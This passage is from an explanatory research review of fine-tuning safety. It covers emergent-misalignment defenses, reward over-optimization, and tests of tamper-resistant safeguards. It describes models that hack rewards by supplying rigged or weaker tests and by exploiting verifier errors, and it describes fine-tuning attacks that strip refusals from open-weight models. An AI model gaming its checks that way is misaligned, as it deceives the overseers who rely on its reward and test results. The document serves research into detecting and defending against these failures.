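A third method selects the safety examples that a misaligned model finds hardest to predict, compared with an aligned one. Each example gets the score

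(L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where L_mis is its average loss under several deliberately misaligned models, L_aligned is its loss under the aligned model, and ε is a small constant. Kaczér and colleagues kept the examples with the highest scores, after removing refusals because these made the model's answers less coherent.

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first number in each cell is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, which should be low. The second is the percentage of bad answers on the subject of the training data, which should stay high because the model was trained to give bad answers on that subject.

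| Training data | No defense | KL penalty | Random safety data | Selected safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0; 51.6 | 0.4; 25.7 | 0.6; 51.7 | 0.3; 52.8 |
| Legal advice | 25.3; 22.7 | 2.2; 8.7 | 2.3; 21.2 | 0.8; 21.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8; 51.7 | 1.6; 35.8 | 4.4; 52.0 | 1.5; 52.4 |
| Security advice | 26.3; 16.8 | 2.0; 6.6 | 1.4; 17.2 | 1.3; 18.2 |

The KL penalty removed over 90 percent of the broad misalignment, but it also cut the trained behavior by 31 to 62 percent. Selected safety data removed about as much misalignment, or more, and left the trained behavior almost intact. On medical data, this is a much better result than early stopping gave Schreiber and Goldstein, who found no good stopping point, although the two teams used different models and tests. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

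How much the KL penalty hurt learning depended on the task. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic exercise in which symbols such as plus and minus swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy on the swapped versions, while the model with the penalty scored 0 or 1 percent. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model knew poorly, where accuracy was 44.6 percent with it and 41.6 percent without. The penalty also made answers more coherent. Kaczér and colleagues report that earlier work found that misalignment spreads again after a little further training without the penalty.

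Mixing in safety data has a different drawback. Randomly chosen examples made answers to general questions less coherent on two of the four datasets. Selected examples avoided this problem, but selecting them requires first training misaligned models and then scoring every candidate. A provider could reuse the result for many customers.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, found the opposite ranking. They trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and had about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers available. Mixing these into the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment but worsened performance on the trained task. A KL penalty gave one of the best trade-offs of the seven methods they tried.

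The amount of safety data can't explain the conflict, since 5 percent of Kaczér and colleagues' dataset is about 270 examples. A likelier reason is that the teams measured KL divergence on different data. Azarbal and colleagues computed it on the safety examples, which left the model free to change its answers to medical questions, while Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the data the model was supposed to learn. The safety examples also differed, and Azarbal and colleagues got better results from mixing when they used a more varied set. Kaczér and colleagues counted answers as misaligned if they scored below 30 out of 100. Azarbal and colleagues used a cutoff of 80, so milder lapses could affect their ranking.

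Azarbal and colleagues add that longer training with the KL penalty improved the trade-off further. More steps therefore need not increase misalignment if something else limits the direction in which the model changes.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with a more targeted experiment, in which 27.7 percent of a model's answers were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers removed a small set of directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Training for that long evidently caused misalignment only when the model could use the first set of directions.

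But blocking a few directions may not work indefinitely. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified 20 internal features that controlled misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added a penalty for strengthening them. After one epoch of training on bad financial advice, the strongest penalty cut misaligned answers from 40 to 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of answers were incoherent. A weaker penalty removed an average of 93 percent of the misalignment across six datasets, with little loss of coherence or task performance.

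When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Their tests suggest that the model had learned to produce the same behavior through other features in the same part of the network. Misalignment stayed lower when they also blocked those features. A developer who uses this kind of defense still needs to limit how long training runs or keep testing the model as it continues.

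## When does more training against a reward make a model worse?

No formula can score how helpful an answer is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward therefore comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict which of two answers people prefer.

The score is a proxy for human judgment. It can be accurate for answers like the ones people compared and badly wrong for others. Training favors any answer with a high score, including answers that score well by mistake, so the score can keep rising after the answers start getting worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimization. It harms the quality that the training was meant to improve, unlike lost refusals and forgotten facts, which are side effects of fine-tuning.

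### True reward rises, then falls

The foundational measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Having people rate answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model, as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion weights on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

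They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights alone, draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, with the optimized model as P. The gold score, set to zero for the starting model, followed

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

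best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be accurate very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite.

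One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With a hundred, it picked a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Single questions don't follow the smooth curve, however. With 30,000 samples, the proxy picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored highly.

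Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the true score to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random errors in the proxy wouldn't explain the decline. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score would be a gain in the true score, so the true score would never fall.

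### Where the peak lies

The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is α − β ln d − β. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with reward R(d*) = β × d*

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the reward peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.48, or about 20 nats.

Without a KL penalty, the divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run c times as long as the best one then ends with a reward of

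c × (1 − ln c) × R(d*)

| Length of run, relative to the best | KL (nats) | True reward | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.52 | 85% |
| 1 | 20 | 1.79 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 45 | 1.60 | 89% |
| 2 | 80 | 1.10 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 148 | 0 | 0% |

The first and last columns are the same for any α and β. If the formula holds, stopping at half the best length loses 15 percent of the maximum gain, and running for twice the best length loses 39 percent. At 2.72 times the best length, the model is no better than when it started. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore err toward stopping early.

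The peak's position depends strongly on the reward model. In the experiments, α was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while β fell as the proxies grew. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example moves the peak from d = 4.48 to 10.3 and raises the reward there from 1.79 to 3.09. The best run would be more than twice as long, so a step limit that suits one reward model can be far from the best limit for the next one.

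The size of the language model mattered less. With the same proxy, a model with 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues tested only those two sizes.

They also used the formula to estimate how much collecting fresh human comparisons during training would help. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final reward rises by βd ln k. In the example, four rounds would raise it from 1.79 to 4.28. They didn't test the estimate's assumption that α and β stay the same in every round.

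### A KL penalty that works like early stopping

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When penalties of different strengths were added, the gold score still depended only on the KL the model reached. The penalty made the KL level off sooner, which left the model at an earlier point on the same curve. Gao and colleagues describe the penalty's effect on the gold score as akin to early stopping.

At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score without raising the gold score, widening the gap between them. This measurement conflicts with Lambert's claim that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL.

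Earlier results from OpenAI fit the early-stopping account. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people rated the models poorly when the penalty coefficient was 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. With no penalty, the run presumably went past the peak, and with a very strong one, the model barely changed. These results don't show that a penalty works better than a shorter run without one.

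Gao and colleagues warn that their finding on KL penalties, the best-known result on the subject, could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default ones. Their algorithm, PPO, also discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the model. This slows the drift from the starting model, and it seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty did, though they don't know why.

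Later work suggests that the route matters as well as the distance. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is

p(answer) ∝ p_start(answer) × exp(reward/β)

If a developer trains to that point, makes the result the new reference model and trains again in the same way, the exponent doubles. A single run with a penalty of β/2 has the same ideal result. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resetting the reference works better than using a weaker penalty from the start. The proposed reason is that each new reference keeps the model near a region where the reward model has already worked well. If the penalty only determined where training stopped on one fixed curve, the two procedures should have done equally well.

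### Why KL is a poor way to compare methods

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model because its divergence with n samples is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so going from 2 nats to 8 takes about 8,000 samples instead of 20. Each reinforcement learning step builds on the one before, so the divergence grows much faster.

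Gao and colleagues conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods optimize. A change in style unrelated to the reward increases KL without changing either score, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal and add little KL. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in that comparison.

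KL predicted true reward well for one method and one reward model, but a KL of 20 nats corresponded to different true rewards under different methods. This limits the view that only the change in a model's outputs matters. The proposed law of forgetting, by contrast, is supposed to hold across methods, and it measures KL in the other direction.

### The same hump without a reward model

Direct preference methods skip the reward model and train on pairs of answers. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

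−ln σ( β × ln[p(w)/p_start(w)] − β × ln[p(l)/p_start(l)] )

where w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, the strength of the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries against human-written ones. Under all three methods, quality rose and then fell as KL grew. When the constraint was loose, most runs were at their best after a quarter of one epoch and had become worse by the end of it.

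The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. The best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, fitted about as well. The results therefore support the idea that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't show which formula describes this pattern.

Model size mattered more here than in the earlier experiments. The smallest model over-optimized almost at once, and the largest over-optimized less. This may be because a model trained with DPO in effect serves as its own reward model, so a larger model also has a better proxy, whereas Gao and colleagues had kept the proxy fixed.

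For DPO and SLiC, training loss and accuracy in telling preferred answers from rejected ones had little relation to the quality of the summaries, so these statistics were of little use for detecting over-optimization. Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for DPO models' tendency to write ever longer answers, but over-optimization remained and may have become worse.

### How far the preference data can carry a model

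A larger set of human comparisons should make the proxy safer to optimize, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one with separate budgets for divergence and data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The gain over the starting model is then at most

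σ × √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order.

Whichever budget is smaller sets the limit. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), more optimization can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are best. The bound levels off past that point, so it doesn't predict how steeply a real model declines.

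Because of the logarithm, extra data helps surprisingly little. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful divergence from about 7 to 13 nats and the ceiling on the gain by 37 percent. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, 500 times as much data would justify only 37 percent more steps.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, ln M fit the best true reward almost as well as its square root did, explaining 99.0 percent of the variation compared with 99.2 percent. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better when the labels had no noise. Growth in proportion to M or √M fit much worse.

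The researchers enlarged the dataset by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each. More data also meant more variety, so it is unclear which of these helped. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool instead of training a language model against the proxies, so it is also unknown how Adam, the learning rate and the number of steps would affect the law.

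### Long runs with little or no penalty

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still include a KL penalty as of 2026. Practice is different for reasoning models, which developers often train with rewards from a program that checks whether a final answer is right or code passes its tests. The objective in *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe for such training, has no KL term, and *UloRL* (2025) also leaves it out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without that term, the objective does not refer to the starting model.

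In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA kept a penalty for moving away from a reference model, but with a coefficient of only 0.0001. At the theoretical optimum, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer with a reward of 1 over a wrong one by exp(10,000), so the penalty hardly restricts where training could end up and can only influence the path it takes. NVIDIA also reset the reference model to a recent checkpoint several times, usually when validation scores dropped or stalled. After a reset, the penalty pulls the model towards that checkpoint instead of the original model.

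The training improved a model with 1.5 billion weights by 14.7 percent on math and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. One stage ended when the model began to repeat its answers without stopping, and NVIDIA changed the reward to penalize this. The result is good evidence that long runs can keep improving a model, but the method included people watching the validation scores and intervening.

These runs are large by the standards of safety research. NVIDIA's took about 16,000 GPU-hours at a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Under Adam, 1,000 updates at that rate can move a weight by about 0.002, nearly five times the most it could move in the 43-step runs on insecure code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training R1-Zero, a reasoning model with 660 billion weights, took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, or roughly 100,000 GPU-hours. Developers of closed models rarely publish such figures. By comparison,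 *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted its curves to the first 200 steps and extrapolated to step 350.

When DeepSeek's researchers used a learned reward for helpfulness, the model exploited the reward's flaws and got worse at complex reasoning.

### Do rewards checked by programs escape the curve?

NVIDIA's report argues that verifiable rewards avoid the weaknesses of learned ones. A perfect checker would leave no gap between the proxy and the truth on the tasks it covers. Studies of training at scale, such as *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), seem to support NVIDIA's argument. That paper models the pass rate on held-out problems as a curve that rises with compute and then levels off, but a curve of that shape can't represent a decline, and an answer that fools the checker counts as a success.

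*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) illustrates how a model can get worse while its reward rises. The reward is the share of answers that are correct plus the share that are wrong but accepted by the verifier. If training lowers the correct share from 50 to 45 percent and raises the accepted wrong share from 10 to 45 percent, the reward rises from 60 to 90 percent even though the model gives fewer correct answers.

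One advantage of program-checked rewards over learned ones is that a pass-or-fail reward has a maximum, whereas a learned score can usually go higher. The common algorithms compare several answers to the same prompt, so a prompt gives no training signal when all its answers pass. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), rewards based only on outcomes reached their maximum within a few steps and gave almost no training signal afterwards. DAPO, however, drops prompts on which all the answers pass or all fail, so training continues on prompts that still provide a signal.

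Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, describe in the most detail when hacking starts. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights on programming problems, in 325 runs. In most runs, a program could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by supplying its own, weaker tests. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. These hacks include some working programs that came with rigged tests.

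Even with the same starting model, the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem all changed when hacking began, so the model's initial rate of hacking didn't determine the onset. Sampling more answers made hacking begin earlier, probably because the model was more likely to find the trick by chance. Hacking also began earlier when training started with easy problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems grouped late in the run, when correct programs are too rare to compete with hacks.

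Results from Deng and colleagues hint that a lower learning rate can delay hacking past the end of a run. Their usual rate was 7 × 10⁻⁵, but they tested one recipe at 3 × 10⁻⁵. For that recipe, their simulator and a prediction based on repeated real runs both predicted the onset of hacking with exactly zero error. That would happen if no run reached the onset, because they then recorded the last step instead. The lower rate may have slowed all learning, so this doesn't show that the model could have learned the task fully without hacking.

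Chance also affects the time to onset. When they used five real runs to predict the median onset in five others with identical settings, the average error was 24 percent. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, had an error of 11 percent. They also used it to choose problem orders that nearly doubled the time to onset, with slightly more correct code before onset.

### Step size can decide which errors grow

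Researchers disagree about whether training amplifies hacks or only preserves those that the starting model already produced. Li, Pandey and Chen (*Wrong the Same Way*, 2026) studied this in a model with about 100,000 weights, small enough for them to calculate every answer's probability exactly. The model learned 64 multiplication problems, and the checker accepted both the correct product and one particular wrong answer to each problem.

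In theory, training with a KL penalty makes accepted answers more likely without changing their proportions, so the share of hacks among them stays the same. Real training departs from this because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Accepting a kind of wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely.

Before training, about 13 percent of accepted answers were hacks. The table shows the change after 400 steps with Adam, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

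| Where the checker accepts a given wrong answer | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| On one problem only | −10.4 | −9.8 |
| On all 64 problems | +2.8 | +60.0 |

In the bottom row, both learning rates brought the checker's reward to within about 0.001 of the best value, but the higher rate left far more hacks. In this small-scale case, a developer looking only at the reward couldn't have told the two groups of models apart. At a rate of 0.01, training amplified even the wrong answers that only one problem accepted.

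A KL penalty did not stop the hacking. When each wrong answer was rewarded on only one problem, training without a penalty removed most hacks. A strong penalty kept the model close to its starting behavior, including the hacks, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers beforehand, and at the lower rate the results for the widely accepted answer varied a lot between runs. Their explanation would still fit some of the conflicting studies. If it is right, more training should increase the use of a trick that works everywhere, such as editing the test file, but not the exploitation of scattered errors in individual tests.

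The effects of reward hacking can also spread beyond the training task. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, in which hacking in production training led to broader misalignment. Deng and colleagues cite an Anthropic report from August 2026 that new hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than developers could filter or fix them.

### Finding the point to stop

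Many tasks fall between those scored by human preference and those a simple program can score. For these, developers write a list of criteria for each prompt and have a judge model check them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions. It compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both against three frontier models.

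With the weak judge, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, again rose and then fell. It peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. For a run 2.25 times the best length, the formula by Gao and colleagues would predict a loss of 57 percent of the gain, if d again grew in proportion to the number of steps. The actual loss was smaller, though the two experiments differ in almost every setting. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint.

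During the medical run with the weak judge, the share of newly satisfied criteria that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. The share also rose for models with 14 and 32 billion weights. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

The training reward didn't show when to stop, since it was highest at or near the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the criteria in view, then compare the probability it gives those answers with and without the criteria. The gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking mid-run. In all four main runs, the measure's best point came within 100 steps of the best score from the frontier models. This makes it only a rough guide, because the runs lasted several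 hundred steps.

Even the stronger judge could check only what the criteria covered. When frontier models compared answers without the criteria, they preferred those from the model before training. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Training had already gone too far for overall quality, although the score on the criteria had not yet peaked.

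## Do published safety claims hold at other training budgets?

Researchers usually test a safety claim at one step count and at most a few learning rates. A safeguard that works after 500 steps could fail after 5,000, or after 500 at a different learning rate. The ranking of two protective methods could reverse if each used settings that suit it. Damage that appears after 80 steps could shrink or grow by step 640.

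### Safeguards meant to survive further training

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and a short run on harmful examples usually removes its refusals. Developers want safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning, a property called tamper resistance. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported the first safeguards for large language models with strong tamper resistance.

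Their method, TAR, rehearses the attack. It first suppresses the unwanted knowledge with an existing technique. Then, at each of 750 updates, it simulates fine-tuning runs of 64 steps and adjusts the original weights so that those runs would fail. For biosecurity, it minimizes

4 × (tamper-resistance loss after the simulated attack) + (loss on other material)

where the second term also keeps the model's internal activations on other material close to their earlier values.

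A defense can look strong because its test is short. Early on, the researchers trained the model to maximize the attacker's prediction loss, but that loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then stayed low. The safeguard would have done well in a very short test. They switched to maximizing entropy, which makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible, and this eventually blocked the attacker throughout the simulated run.

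They then attacked the protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 fine-tuning configurations in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity. The configurations varied the optimizer, learning rate, schedule, batch size, data and number of steps. The default was 500 steps, about eight times as long as the simulated attacks. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, where guessing would score 25%.

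| Subject | No defense | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | General knowledge, no defense | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The best of the other methods averaged 61.3, 44.3 and 41.3 percent after the same attacks, so TAR was a large improvement. It also lowered general knowledge scores by about 11 points. The benefit for refusals was much smaller. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 percent of the time against TAR and 72.5 percent against the ordinary model.

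An average over attacks is a poor measure of security, because an attacker needs only one configuration that works. The biosecurity average of 35.2 percent could result from four of the 26 attacks restoring all the knowledge and the other 22 restoring almost none. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that robustness varied under methods such as LoRA and under some learning rates that differed from those in the simulated attacks. They suggest that further training could patch such gaps, but defenders can patch only the gaps they know about.

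*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered pretraining data, left TAR out of its comparisons because the method takes a lot of compute and is delicate. It also cites two outside evaluations, which found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

Other defenses have the same problem as TAR. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Stephen Casper and others, which found that papers on such defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When outside teams test them, the best defenses last only several hundred steps. This gap can arise without any cheating, because designers choose their test attacks while they build a defense, whereas outside testers can look for settings the designers didn't consider.

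Hossain and colleagues developed a benchmark from SafeTuneBed to do this systematically. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defenses, against nine kinds of attack. For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10 percent. Every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 under at least one attack.

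The limit on lost knowledge prevents the opposite mistake, in which an overly aggressive attack makes a safeguard look worse than it is. Without the limit, the search chose settings that cut Qwen3-8B's knowledge score from 59 to 18 percent. A model that has lost this much knowledge may comply with every request and still be of little use to a criminal. The limit is only approximate, because the knowledge test had 560 questions, which gives a single score a margin of error of about 4 points. That is nearly as large as the drop the search allowed for a model scoring 45 percent.

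The published TAR model did somewhat better than the undefended one, with a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower. But before the attack it scored only about 18 percent on the knowledge test, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of that loss to answers in the wrong format. Their benchmark measures refusals, so their results don't directly contradict TAR's results on biosecurity knowledge.

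They also showed that the same defense can pass or fail depending on the attack. They weakened one attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2 percent harmful data, and tuned two defenses against it. Tuning one of them, Booster, lowered the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the raw Llama-3-8B. Under the full-strength attack, every version of both defenses scored at least 0.82, so reporting only the weakened attack on Qwen3-8B would have made Booster look very effective. The weakened attack differed in its data as well as its length, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the number of steps alone.

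### Filtered pretraining data

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of pretraining, so that there is no suppressed knowledge for an attacker to recover. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by filtering out text related to biological threats, then fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about such threats over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this attack throughout, although it used more steps and more distinct examples than any attack in ten earlier studies.

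The same amount of fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of biothreats either. But it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

The attack ran for 10,000 steps, but all the runs used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16, so the results don't show what a shorter run at a better-chosen rate would do. The reported curves average two runs that trained all the weights with two that used LoRA.

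In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared filtering individual tokens with filtering whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about a 30th.

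These factors describe the model before anyone attacks it, and they are a poor guide to how much fine-tuning an attack takes. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured that amount directly in *DETER*. They removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining text, then fine-tuned each model on medical articles, using whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest for that model. They counted the fine-tuning tokens each model needed to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model did.

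They also tested an added defense. Once every 50 pretraining steps, they took a step that raised the loss on some of the removed medical documents. The table gives the fine-tuning tokens needed, in millions. The unlearning column shows results for a standard unlearning method, applied after pretraining to the model with filtered documents.

| Model size | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, with suppression |
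|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Token-level filtering had a very large advantage over document filtering before an attack, but in the largest model, the attack took only about twice as much training. Suppression during pretraining increased the training needed for an attack about twentyfold, with little damage to general abilities.

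Relative to pretraining, though, these costs are tiny. Glarou and Jaggi used about 20 pretraining tokens per weight, so the largest model saw roughly 20.6 billion. The 2.09 million tokens that overcame suppression are 0.01 percent of that. For the smallest model, the share was 0.017 percent. The attack became more expensive in absolute terms as models grew, but it didn't become more expensive compared with building the model. (They used a milder form of suppression in the largest model, which may have held its figure down.)

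Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens failed in *Deep Ignorance*, while 0.1 million succeeded in Glarou and Jaggi's study, which may partly be because the two studies measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which can improve as soon as the model picks up the vocabulary and style. Their models were also smaller, and their attacker could choose the learning rate. Nobody has yet searched over learning rates on a larger filtered model and scored the results with factual questions, so the claims for filtering are not settled, though they remain better supported than those for TAR.

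Measuring how much training it takes to undo a safeguard is more informative than reporting that the safeguard held up to some chosen step. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) takes the same approach to protein language models, whose developers already rely on data filtering.

### Does one protective method beat another?

Other methods are meant for customers who fine-tune in good faith and want the model to keep refusing harmful requests. SafeLoRA, one of the best known, subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's and treats the difference as a safety direction. After LoRA training, it projects any update that is too far from this direction back onto it. SaLoRA instead tries to preserve the model's internal activations on safety prompts.

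The original papers don't show which method is better. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that the two teams trained different layers, with different LoRA ranks, learning rates and numbers of epochs, and tested them with different harmful requests and judges. Any of these choices could explain either method's good results. The baseline matters just as much, since Kim and colleagues found that better settings alone removed much of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning.

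Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose choosing settings by task accuracy. A researcher trains each method with a range of settings, picks the checkpoint that does best on held-out questions, and only then measures safety. This keeps the researcher from choosing settings that make a favorite method look better, and keeps a method from looking safe merely because the model learned nothing.

This was applied to SafeLoRA with two LoRA ranks, two choices of layers and up to five epochs. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the percentage of harmful responses. The last column gives the results when the researcher instead picks the SafeLoRA checkpoint with the fewest harmful responses.

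| Model and task | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, math | 35.8; 11.2 | 32.7; 7.2 | 31.1; 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 68.5; 6.9 | 67.8; 3.2 | 49.7; 2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, math | 72.8; 8.5 | 79.1; 6.9 | 78.1; 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, math | 76.8; 7.0 | 81.6; 5.9 | 71.0; 5.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 55.4; 10.8 | 47.4; 8.3 | 46.3; 6.0 |
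| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1; 3.6 | 69.9; 6.7 | 67.7; 3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 75.3; 14.2 | 76.8; 8.3 | 76.8; 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7; 5.7 | 75.9; 9.7 | 67.8; 6.6 |

How SafeLoRA compares with ordinary LoRA depends on the rule used to select its checkpoint. For Llama-3.1-8B on math, SafeLoRA lowers accuracy by either less than 1 point or almost 19, depending on the checkpoint, while harm stays nearly the same. On science, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint of the same model is less accurate and more harmful than ordinary LoRA, while the least harmful one looks slightly safer. Comparing the least harmful checkpoints in the last column with ordinary LoRA is also unfair, because only SafeLoRA's checkpoint was selected for low harm.

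SafeLoRA is still safer in six of the eight rows when selection is based on accuracy, but some of the gaps are small. With 1,840 test requests and a rate near 5 percent, a difference of less than about 1.4 points could be sampling error.

The proposal is hard to apply to general instruction datasets such as Alpaca, which cause much of the loss of refusals, because they have no accuracy score to select by. The experiment also kept the learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ throughout. In AsFT's tests, two earlier defenses worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, so the learning rate is the setting most likely to change the ranking.

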